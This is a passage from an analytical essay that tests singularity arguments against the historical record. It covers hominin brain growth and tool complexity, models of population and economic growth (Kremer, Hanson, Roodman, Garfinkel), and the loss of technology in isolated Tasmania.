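| 700,000 to 10,000 | growth | 4–7, then 5–18 from 600,000 | wooden spears, by 400,000; Levallois flaking, about 300,000 |

Hominins with ape-sized brains were flaking stone more than a million years before the first clear growth in brain volume. Later changes in tools and brain size roughly coincided. The earliest hand-axes date from the first phase of brain growth, and the second phase began within about 100,000 years of the rise in tool complexity.

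*Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* supports the idea that hand-axes were a real advance, even though they added few steps. It measured how deeply actions were nested inside larger units, as clauses are in a sentence. Nesting was deepest in Acheulean toolmaking, shallower in Oldowan toolmaking, and shallowest in chimpanzee tool use. But Oldowan sequences followed more separate rules than Acheulean ones, so the ranking depends on which kind of complexity one measures.

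The data are not precise enough to establish that brains grew first and better tools followed, although the later dates fit that order. Each of Gingerich's intervals contains about 4,000 generations, and his second growth phase could reasonably have started several hundred thousand years before or after the change in tools.

For roughly 800,000 years after the first growth phase, hominins had much larger brains than *Australopithecus*, yet their stone tools hardly became more complex. So larger brains were not enough to keep technology accelerating. The earlier slowness of the Oldowan does not seem to be the result of toolmaking repeatedly dying out. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap between African sites long enough to suggest that it had. Small improvements may still have appeared and been lost. Paige suggests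 that improvements could stop accumulating when a longer procedure took more effort to learn than it was worth, particularly for hominins with short childhoods.

### Why brain volume is a weak proxy

Some of the increase in brain size came with larger bodies. Püschel and colleagues found that brain size increased with body size across species but not within them. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities Than Brain Anatomy* argues that brains may have grown mainly because bodies did, as hominins became better at finding food. This explanation seems less likely for the last 500,000 years, when brain size rose more independently of body size.

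Brain volume also does not measure a brain's organisation. Key reports that derived features of the frontal lobes, which include an area important for speech, appeared only after 1.7 million years ago, in *Homo erectus*, the hominin usually associated with the first hand-axes. A brain could therefore become more capable without becoming larger. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, made sophisticated tools with a brain of only about 430 cubic centimetres. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, and their tools took nine to 13 steps to make, well within the range for modern humans at the time.

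Brain size also varies considerably among living people. In a sample of 906 people that Gingerich used, the standard deviation of brain weight was about 10% of the average. These differences mean that one cannot convert brain volume into research ability, but they do not show that a threefold increase had no effect on ability.

### Did small changes in brains bring large returns?

Yudkowsky uses hominid evolution to argue against a fizzle. If gains in ability became steeply harder, evolution should have needed far longer for each major improvement in brains. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. On current dates it was, if anything, shorter, at about 1.7 million years compared with more than two million. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", though he thinks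 a more careful one leads to roughly the same conclusion.

The returns also look large compared with the change in the brain. Brain volume roughly tripled, while the human lineage went from striking stone flakes to designing computers. If evolution could get so much from a modest change without further improvements becoming steeply harder, an AI that redesigned itself might too.

However, elapsed time is a poor measure of how difficult a change was to evolve. Gingerich estimated that brain size typically shifted by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about the same as biologists measure for traits in living species. If every shift had gone in the same direction, the whole increase of about 13 standard deviations would have taken some 90 generations. It actually took more than 120,000. No population could keep up the faster pace, but the gap suggests that the main limit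 was how often the benefits of a larger brain outweighed its need for more food, rather than how hard a larger brain was to evolve. Püschel and colleagues also found that brain size increased faster in later species. If this happened because selection for large brains became stronger, equal periods of time do not indicate equally difficult changes.

A different reply is that most technological progress came from culture. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models brains as organs that evolved to store and manage information, much of it learned from others. On this view, larger brains helped hominins absorb what earlier generations had discovered, and most of the benefit came from that growing stock of know-how. Paige gives the example of Hawaiian craftsmen, who made four-sided stone adzes until about 200 years ago. Few modern flintknappers have the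 skill to reproduce them. Their brains are as good as the Hawaiians', but they lack the training. Comparing what a chimpanzee and an engineer can build therefore compares one animal's abilities with those of a person plus thousands of generations of accumulated knowledge.

This reply greatly weakens the inference from tripled brains to computers, but the brain is still relevant. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, yet they have not accumulated technology at anything like the human rate, so some change in hominin minds or ways of life must have made cumulative culture possible. If a modest change in the brain did this, its effect was enormous, but much of that effect took thousands of generations to appear and depended on how many people could share ideas. The gain may also have been possible only once, because further brain growth could not start cumulative culture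 a second time.

### Brains and culture as causes of each other

The choice between brains and culture is partly artificial, because each changed the other. Biologists call this gene-culture coevolution. The best-known example is recent. Where people kept herds for milk, natural selection favoured those who could digest milk as adults, and their descendants could then rely more on herding.

Key describes a similar loop for the Stone Age. Brains use a lot of energy. Cutting tools gave hominins better access to meat and other rich foods, which could support a larger brain and a smaller gut. Hominins with larger brains could then do more difficult hunting and make better tools, which improved their diet again. Teaching may have worked the same way. Once survival depended on toolmaking, selection would have favoured those who could explain it or follow an explanation, and better communication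 would have helped new techniques spread. Püschel and colleagues note that faster brain growth in later species fits such feedback, although their data do not show which part of culture was involved.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the evolution of the hand. A hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a small projection that steadies the joint under heavy loads. The projection may have allowed hominins to make and use hand-axes, or generations of using hand-axes may have favoured it. Key calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. Toolmaking can also change a brain within one lifetime. Key describes a study by Hecht and colleagues in which training modern volunteers to make stone tools changed the structure of connections between two regions of their brains.

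Feedback between brains and tools makes the record harder to interpret than an ordinary confound would. If climate had driven both, researchers could in principle measure the climate and adjust for it. With feedback, brains and tools each cause part of the change in the other. Even perfect dates would not show how much each contributed, because every advance in tools would follow one change in the brain and precede another.

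This loop is also the closest historical parallel to the one in Good's argument. Yudkowsky is right that farmers and scientists could not use their gains to get larger brains, but over two million years natural selection probably turned their ancestors' gains into larger brains. Both records have a plateau lasting most of a million years, however, so the loop did not produce continuous acceleration. A loop between technology and intelligence can evidently stall if the returns are too small. The plateau is much weaker evidence about how fast such a loop could run in machines, because natural selection needs many generations for each round and is not directed at producing better designers.

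### After brains stopped growing

Brain size and technology are easier to separate in the most recent part of the record. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) looked for dates at which the trend in brain size changed. They found changes at 2.1 and 1.5 million years ago, and found that human brains had shrunk within the last 3,000 years. According to *Discover*, which puts their sample at 985 brain sizes, they suggested that the advances of civilisation at that time might have caused the shrinkage.

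In 2022 the anthropologists Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data and found no such reduction. Villmoare told his university, UNLV, that brain size had not changed in 30,000 years, and remarked that the supposed shrinkage coincided with Egypt's New Kingdom and the development of Chinese script. Disabled World's *The Human Brain Did Not Shrink 3,000 Years Ago* reports their view that it had probably not changed in 300,000 years. DeSilva's team replied that the critics had used only portions of the dataset, and stood by its finding.

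The date of 3,000 years ago is less certain than the claim that brains shrank somewhat at some point since the last Ice Age. Gingerich also found a slight fall at the end of his series, and *Neuro-hormonal Regulation* puts the decline over the last 10,000 years at about 10%, or one standard deviation. Neither side in the dispute thinks that brains grew during this time, when people took up farming, metalworking and writing.

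Some earlier advances also came without an obvious change in the brain. *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition* measured the amount of cutting edge that toolmakers in southern Jordan got from their stone. The big improvement came with the spread of bladelets (very small blades) within the last 50,000 years. This was later than the change in tool types that archaeologists use to mark the start of the Upper Paleolithic, and long after *Homo sapiens* appeared.

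In Paige's earlier dataset, the median stone-tool recipe rose from five steps before about 770,000 years ago to ten between then and 12,000 years ago, but only to 11.5 afterwards. Step counts miss most of the technological acceleration of the last 12,000 years because the most important new techniques no longer involved chipping stone. Brain volume stayed level or fell over the same period, so growth in brain size cannot explain this part of the acceleration. Ability could still have changed in ways that cannot be seen in skulls, for example through the recent genetic selection that some economic historians have proposed for England.

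## World population and output since 10,000 BCE

Human brains stopped growing at least 10,000 years ago, but the population kept rising, and for most of that time it rose faster and faster. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and extended it until it reached infinity, on Friday, 13 November 2026. They presumably meant the date as a joke, but their curve fitted the past well, and people still cite records like theirs as evidence of a coming singularity.

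Most later authors use the population figures in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Kremer (1993). For 10,000 BCE to 1900, Kremer relied mainly on an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. DeLong (1998) combined Kremer's figures with estimates of income per person to get gross world product, the total output of the world economy. For most of history, gross world product grew at nearly the same rate as population because income per person hardly changed. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) also uses Kremer's population figures. Because these studies share the same early record, their agreement does not confirm that it is accurate.

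### How more people could speed up growth

Kremer's model explains accelerating growth without any change in human minds. It has three steps.

1. Technology and labour produce output. With a fixed amount of land, output is Y = Ap^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is below 1. Income per person is then Ap^(α−1), which falls as population rises, because more people share the same land.
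2. Income limits population, as Thomas Malthus argued. Population grows when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. It therefore settles where income equals ȳ, which gives p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)). If 1−α is one third, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.
3. People produce ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention without using it up. The growth rate of technology is therefore gp, where g is research productivity per person.

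By the second step, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Substituting the growth rate from the third step gives a population growth rate of kp, where k = g/(1−α). Therefore dp/dt = kp², which is hyperbolic growth. A population of p takes 1/(2kp) years to double, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into 1/(kp) years. Because g stays constant, inventors in 1900 are no more able in the model than those in 5000 BCE, but there are far more of them.

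The model can also explain long periods of very little change. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that technological progress was extremely slow for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. A few million people scattered across the world would produce few ideas even if each was as able as anyone alive today.

Kremer tested the prediction that population growth is proportional to population. His main estimate was about 0.52% a year for every billion people. The table compares that rule with some of his data. Each growth rate covers the period from the date shown to the next date in his full series.

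| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth at 0.52% per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.0021% |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% | 0.0026% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 0.026% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
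| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The rule fits population growth well from 1500 to 1900, apart from a few disasters that the table leaves out, but it fits the distant past poorly. In 5000 BCE population was growing about 13 times as fast as the rule implies, and in 1000 BCE about five times as fast. Kremer's fit still accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. That figure mostly reflects the last few centuries, because an error of 0.03 percentage points in 5000 BCE is tiny next to modern rates of 1% or 2%.

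### Why the series cannot separate numbers from ability

Kremer's simplest model holds research productivity constant, but the data are also consistent with changing productivity. The growth rate of technology could instead be proportional to q × p^λ, where q is average research ability and λ again measures how much additional people help.

Now suppose population and the growth rate of technology both rise tenfold. Then q × 10^λ has to account for a factor of ten, so q must have changed by a factor of 10^(1−λ):

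- if λ is 1, q stayed the same
- if λ is 0.5, q rose about 3.2 times
- if λ is 1.2, because large populations allow more specialisation and contact, q fell by 37%.

All three histories produce the same population series. More dates would not distinguish them, because a q that rises in step with population has the same effect on the series as a larger λ.

Between 10,000 BCE and 1800, population in Kremer's series rose 225-fold and its growth rate about 128-fold. This implies that q fell 43% if λ is 1, but rose more than eightfold if λ is 0.5. Since brains did not grow over that period, biology is unlikely to have produced an eightfold rise. The estimate of q also reflects schooling, writing, tools and freedom to experiment, so research ability in the strict sense could account for anywhere from none to all of a change in q.

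Existing technology may also explain the acceleration. Kremer considers the general form dA/dt = gp^ψA^φ, in which φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders further invention, and says that the population series alone cannot identify both exponents. In an extreme case, ψ is 0 and φ is about 4. Population size then has no effect on invention, and technology accelerates by itself at just the pace needed to make population growth proportional to population.

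He rules this case out with modern data. If φ were 4, the postwar doubling of technology would have made technology grow eight times as fast, which did not happen. More generally, he argues that φ cannot be above 1, because growth in income per person has not kept speeding up as such a model requires. He infers from this that ψ must be at least about 1. But this assumes g is unrelated to population. If g rose with population, a smaller ψ would fit equally well.

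Kremer allowed that g may have changed. He found some evidence that growth before 200 BCE was faster than his rule implies, and suggested the settlement of new land and biological evolution as possible reasons. He also thought research productivity may have risen around 1800. His longest series begins a million years ago with *Homo erectus*, so a single model with constant g covers the last great expansion of the human brain. *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013) examines whether people's capacity to innovate evolved as the population grew.

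Separating q from λ requires evidence from outside the series. Kremer looked for it in regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years.

### Hanson's eras

Others interpret nearly the same data as a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) started from DeLong's output series, replaced its oldest entries with newer estimates based on genetics, and fitted a combination of exponentials to two million years of output, preferring a version with three eras.

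| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The date for industry is odd because the model blends each era into the next, and its transition to industry is so gradual that the new mode of growth overtakes the old one only in 2020. A simpler version sums four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson found the 58-year mode hard to interpret and thought it was there mainly to smooth the transition between farming and industry.

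The average error was 1.7% for the three-era model and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. That comparison favors the three-era model, because a model with more adjustable numbers usually fits better. Hanson also ran a harder test by fitting the models only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. Output grew 37-fold over that century, while the four-exponential model forecast 35-fold growth and the three-era model he preferred forecast 22-fold.

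Hanson's explanation of the jumps does not involve smarter people either. A faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Farming populations grew for several millennia before they made up most of the world economy, so total growth sped up only once farming was a large part of it. For industry, he tentatively pointed to science, suggesting that networks of specialists had begun to spread knowledge in a new way. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double.

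Hanson lists an era of brain growth before the hunting era. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last 550 million years. This is the only era on his list defined by anything close to intelligence, and it is by far the slowest.

Hanson calculated that if the next jump resembles the earlier ones, the economy will start doubling every one to two weeks, probably within a century. (In another version of the paper, Hanson gives the doubling time in days.) The calculation extrapolates from three ratios between doubling times, one of which compares brain size with output. There is also an early sign that the three-era model may be wrong. It implied that growth would keep speeding up through 2020 towards a six-year doubling time, but the latest doubling of world output took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

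### Roodman's model with random shocks

Plagues, wars and lucky inventions make history depart from a fitted curve, but neither a smooth hyperbola nor a set of exponentials includes an estimate of how much. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) builds chance into the growth process itself. Roughly, the growth rate of world output y at each moment is sy^B + δ plus a random shock, where s and δ are constants. A shock changes the size of the economy and therefore all later growth. For example, if a plague delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, everything that depends on the wheel would come later too.

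The exponent B measures how strongly the economy's growth rate depends on its size. Growth is exponential apart from the shocks when B is 0, and its underlying tendency is hyperbolic when B is above 0. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from output data since 10,000 BCE. Ignoring δ, each doubling of the economy therefore raises its growth rate by about 46%, whereas under Kremer's proportional rule the growth rate doubles.

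The lower estimate can reverse the conclusion about whether people became better at research, even though both estimates are respectable and draw on overlapping data. Output was roughly proportional to population until about 1800. If growth rose as population to the power 0.55, a tenfold larger population grew only about 3.5 times as fast. With λ at 0.5, q then rose by just 12%, whereas under Kremer's rule it rose to 3.2 times its earlier level. With λ at 1, the lower estimate implies that q fell by almost two-thirds.

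In a plain-language account for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Roodman described 20 simulated histories that all began with the world economy of 10,000 BCE. One took off by 3000 BCE, while others had not by 5000 CE. The actual series mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a larger set of 10,000 simulations. When started from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years, for output becoming infinite, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that it never does.

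Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion only one of several possibilities, but it remained almost certain in the model. The tiny probability of avoiding one assumes that the equation holds forever, and does not account for the far larger chance that the equation is wrong.

Roodman also measured where his model fits poorly. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. The same test put output in 1870 and 1913 above the 90th percentile. The last four data points, since 1990, were all unusually low. If the model were right, highs and lows would be scattered at random. The three highs in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern, and the run of lows suggests another break later.

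Roodman used a toy economy to show why standard economics can produce such a curve. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Suppose reinvestment doubles all four in a generation. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Four times the output allows four times the reinvestment, so each input then gains four units instead of one and reaches 6, which raises output to 6 × 6 = 36. Growth speeds up because higher output allows more investment in every input, including technology.

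Textbook models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy. Roodman argues that these models produce steady growth only when economists assume it. His theory explains acceleration much more easily than it explains the steady growth of rich countries such as the United States, where income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820.

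### The break around 1960

Under hyperbolic growth, the time an economy takes to double is a fixed fraction of the time left before its output would become infinite. On a graph of doubling times against dates, the points lie on a straight line that falls to zero. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, drew such a graph for the world economy. For most of history, the points lay close to a line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century. According to the post, that pattern ended in 1960.

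World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Output growth has slowed less, but it is also now below what the curve predicts. With B at 0.55 and output reaching infinity in 2047, the curve predicts that the doubling that began in 2019 will take about nine years, whereas the previous doubling took 19.

Kremer's fuller model predicts the slowdown in population growth. Population takes time to adjust to better technology, so as technology improves faster, births fail to keep up and income per person begins to rise. Richer people eventually have fewer children, partly because schooling lasts longer and parents' time is worth more, and population growth falls. This breaks the loop at the step from more food to more people, and it can happen without any resource running out.

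The statistical evidence for a break in 1970 was weak when Kremer wrote. One of his tests showed little sign of it, and another detected it only when he weighted all intervals equally, regardless of length. Three more decades of falling population growth have since confirmed the break.

Hardly anyone would infer from the slowdown in population growth after 1960 that people became less able, since a shift to smaller families explains it well. By the same reasoning, the earlier rise in the growth rate is poor evidence that people had been becoming more able.

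For the old feedback loop to restart, extra output would again have to produce extra researchers, which is why forecasters ask whether AI could take the place of population growth.

### How much of the early record is real?

The strongest criticism of the series is Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), which found very little support for a hyperbolic trend from the start of farming to the twentieth century. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thought a one-off transition explained that at least as well as a hyperbolic trend would.

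Much of the early data is guesswork. Garfinkel says Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE trace back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones admitting that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

Kremer's appendix shows how far the guesses differ. For 4000 BCE, his main series has 7 million people, while Edward Deevey's has 86.5 million. For year 1, the main series has 170 million, and the midpoint of John Durand's range is 300 million. The difference for year 1 is enough to remove the acceleration. In the main series, population grew by about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to year 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. With Durand's figures for year 1 and 1500, those rates become 0.043% and 0.035%.

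Even if the numbers are right, they do not clearly favour a hyperbola. Garfinkel fitted an equation in which the population growth rate is proportional to P^b. Using data up to 1700, he got a range for b of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth. When he added the data one date at a time, b did not become clearly positive until about 1750. Giving longer intervals more weight made b positive much earlier, but mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

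Including the Industrial Revolution makes b positive, but this cannot show which of the two accounts is right. Garfinkel gives the example of a world with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. Fitting the equation to that world's data would also give a positive b, although its growth rate jumped only once.

He also looked at a newer kind of population estimate, which archaeologists make by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, such as bones and charcoal, from each period. Many of these regional records show a sharp spike in growth, which the archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many of them, population then stays flat or falls, whereas under hyperbolic growth it would rise even faster.

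Garfinkel also doubts Kremer's explanation. He argues that much of the growth before industry came from clearing land, spreading crops and accumulating draft animals, and that invention played a smaller part. In Kremer's regional figures, China's population tripled between 1500 and 1800. One major reason was that maize and potatoes from the Americas grew on land unsuited to rice or wheat. This growth depended more on contact with another continent's crops than on new Chinese inventors. Garfinkel thinks human evolution may have been the main force behind population growth before farming, so rising ability would matter most in that period.

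Garfinkel offers a deliberately unfair test of the idea that population size explains nearly everything. He imagines a larger Earth in 10,000 BCE with as many hunter-gatherers as there were people in 2020. If early discoveries were even slightly easier than later ones, Kremer's theory implies that these hunter-gatherers would soon innovate faster than we do. Garfinkel finds it suspicious that institutions, culture and energy sources make so little difference in the theory. But Roodman pointed out to him that economists usually count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that larger populations may improve those faster too.

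Economists still disagree about the premodern record. DeLong (2026) replied to Rafael Guthman, who had described great waves of growth before modern times. DeLong agreed that premodern living standards were not constantly miserable, but argued that their rises and falls illustrate Malthusian dynamics rather than refute them. The dispute matters for Kremer's model, which uses population to infer the level of technology. If incomes could rise for centuries at a time, population is a less reliable guide to technology during those periods.

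### Christiano's and Roodman's replies

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the data for years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show acceleration. An error of 50% in the population estimate for year 1 would overturn the comparison, and he thought the real errors could easily be larger. But he thought this only removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and added none for sudden jumps.

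Christiano also objected to treating jumps as the natural alternative. A model with three separate exponentials has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola with noise, so it should fit better even if it is false. He added that three clean exponentials fit the data since 1500, the best available, badly because those data show growth speeding up over several centuries. He said that individual runs of a noisy model of continuous growth look much like the radiocarbon spikes. He also distrusted the radiocarbon method for periods when people were changing how they lived, since they would leave different kinds of remains.

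Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years need not look like two exponentials joined together, so growth in the centuries after 1500 is not evidence against one. This seems right, but if a transition may take almost any shape, the claim that one occurred is hard to refute and gives little basis for predicting when another might come.

Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. Kremer's rule of exact proportionality corresponds to B = 1, but growth reaches infinity in finite time for any B above 0, so rejecting B = 1 does not reject hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel agreed that B above 0 was the more important hypothesis and that his document had mixed the two hypotheses. His range of −0.2 to 0.5 for the data up to 1700 excludes Kremer's rule but is consistent with either weaker hyperbolic growth or no hyperbolic growth.

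Roodman agreed that growth may have sped up in episodes, as his own results for the nineteenth century suggest. He did not find this reassuring, because Hanson's eras also point toward a singularity. If each jump brings a much shorter doubling time and the next jump follows after a similar number of doublings, the jumps come closer and closer together.

Garfinkel has the better case on the data before 1500, which are too poor to establish hyperbolic growth. Christiano and Roodman are right that the data are also too poor to rule it out. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, similarly describes the record as a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

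### If the hyperbola is real

If better data confirmed Kremer's curve back to 10,000 BCE, that would be good evidence of feedback in which a larger human economy grows faster, but not of growing intelligence, because the simplest model that produces the curve holds individual intelligence constant. If λ is well below 1, something else must have risen along with population, but books and schools would be as plausible as ability.

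The curve also would not support the crucial step in Good's argument, that more able designers can design still more able ones. In Kremer's loop, ideas lead to more people, who are no better at having ideas than their parents. The nearest future equivalent would be an economy that used its output to make more AI researchers of the same ability, which is the labour explosion described earlier. Such an economy could grow extremely fast, but Kremer's curve provides no evidence of how much faster it would grow if each researcher were also more able.

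The history weakens the assumption that growth must continue at its recent pace. Garfinkel thought that even someone who believed in only two past jumps in growth, from farming and industry, could reasonably put the chance of at least one more above 50%. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* includes a similar argument from ignorance. Growth has sped up greatly in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, so we should allow some chance that it will do so again.

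That argument works whether the past cause was population size, knowledge or ability, so it cannot help decide among them. Deciding would require comparing places where people began with much the same abilities and tools but lived in populations of very different sizes.

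## Isolated societies: Tasmania, Australia and the Americas

The end of the last ice age created something close to that comparison. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. For most of the next 11,500 years, people in the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania had almost no contact with one another. All four regions began with hunter-gatherers but differed enormously in size.

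### Land area and technology in 1500

Kremer treated the flooding as a natural experiment. If every region started with the same technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, larger regions started with more people. In his growth model, these regions should have had more ideas, supported denser populations and pulled further ahead. If technology improves for reasons unrelated to population, land area should make no difference.

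| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers with boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools, none of which Tasmanians had. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if population had no effect, the chance of the four inhabited regions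 falling into this order would be one in 24. Including Flinders Island makes it one in 120. But these odds don't show that population caused the ranking, because any other advantage of large landmasses would produce the same one.

The densities fit less well. Kremer solved his growth equation for each region, which gives a density of 1/(1/d₀ − kTt) after t years, where d₀ is the starting density, T is land area and k is the constant from his population model. He started every region at 0.03 people per square kilometre and chose k to match the Old World. The model then correctly predicted almost no growth in Australia and Tasmania, but it predicted less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. Matching the Old World also required a k of 3.35% a year per billion people, more than six times his estimate from world population.

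The fit is also sensitive to modest changes in the inputs, because with these numbers the model's Old World population becomes infinite around 1573. When Kremer assumed a larger population in 10,000 BCE and treated sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the model's density for the Americas rose to about 0.2.

### How a small group can lose a skill

Slow invention can explain why Tasmanians had few new tools, but not why they would stop making old ones. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) proposed a mechanism for such losses.

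1. N people learn a skill, such as making nets, and each tries to copy the most skilled person.
2. Most copies are worse than the original. The most common result falls short by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn.
3. Learners make different mistakes, with a spread of β, so a few surpass the person they copied through luck or experiment. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be.
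4. The next generation copies the new best person.

Average skill then changes each generation by −α + β(0.577 + ln N). Copying errors lower average skill, and copying the most skilled person raises it. Average skill rises only if N is above e^(α/β − 0.577).

If β is 1, a skill with α = 7 needs about 620 learners to avoid decline, and a harder one with α = 8 needs about 1,670. Henrich illustrated the effect of isolation with a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000. The easier skill then still improves, but by 0.5 per generation instead of 1.9, while the harder skill goes from gaining 0.9 per generation to losing 0.5. An island population can therefore keep improving simple techniques while it loses complex ones.

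Population has a weaker effect in Henrich's model than in Kremer's, where doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology. In Henrich's model, doubling the number of learners adds a fixed 0.69β to each generation's change in skill. This matters most near the threshold, where it can turn a loss of skill into a gain.

Henrich argued that Tasmania fits this pattern. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared, while stone tools became somewhat smaller and finer. When Europeans arrived, the whole Tasmanian tool kit had about 24 items. Mainland Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more. From an estimate of 4,000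 Tasmanians at that time, Henrich calculated that 800 to 1,000 people would be learning a typical skill, after excluding children, older people and the sex that did not practise it.

Climate does not easily explain the difference. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is colder than Tasmania, yet its hunter-gatherers made nets, barbed spears, sewn clothing and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, Tasmanians tied with the Tiwi for the simplest food-getting tools. The Tiwi were about 5,500 people who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland.

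### What did Tasmanians lose?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, accept that Tasmanians stopped making bone points, but say that this is the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Tasmanians had made the points by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on a rough surface. They went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters, bark canoes and certain stone tools, which were all harder to produce, although under Henrich's model they should have lost the hardest skills first.

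Vaesen and colleagues called the Tasmanian canoes seaworthy, whereas Henrich described crude rafts that women usually pulled while swimming alongside. Kremer noted that Tasmanians had probably invented their boat about 4,000 years ago, long after the island became isolated.

The evidence about fishing is also disputed. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and early European visitors reported that the islanders refused to eat fish. One archaeologist suggested that the older fish bones came from the stomachs of seals and that Tasmanians had never fished. Henrich replied that seal bones still appear after the fish bones disappear. He added that his argument did not depend on fishing, because it would be just as puzzling if people on a cool island had never fished.

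Henrich wrote that Tasmanians had lost or never developed most of the missing tools. The distinction matters for his model because tools that nobody on the island ever made are not evidence of decay. Kremer's comparison requires only that technology stayed simpler in Tasmania than in larger regions, which neither side denies.

### Who learns from whom

Vaesen and colleagues also objected that nobody has observed a society in which everyone copies the most skilled person. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. If people copied only their parents, or only the most common behaviour, population size would have no such effect.

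Henrich's original paper partly anticipated this criticism. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula for the change in skill is multiplied by p. As long as p is above zero, this slows the change without moving the threshold between gain and loss. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the critics with evidence that p is above zero. Among the Aka of central Africa, for example, boys learn basic skills from their parents, but young men also learn from great elephant hunters.

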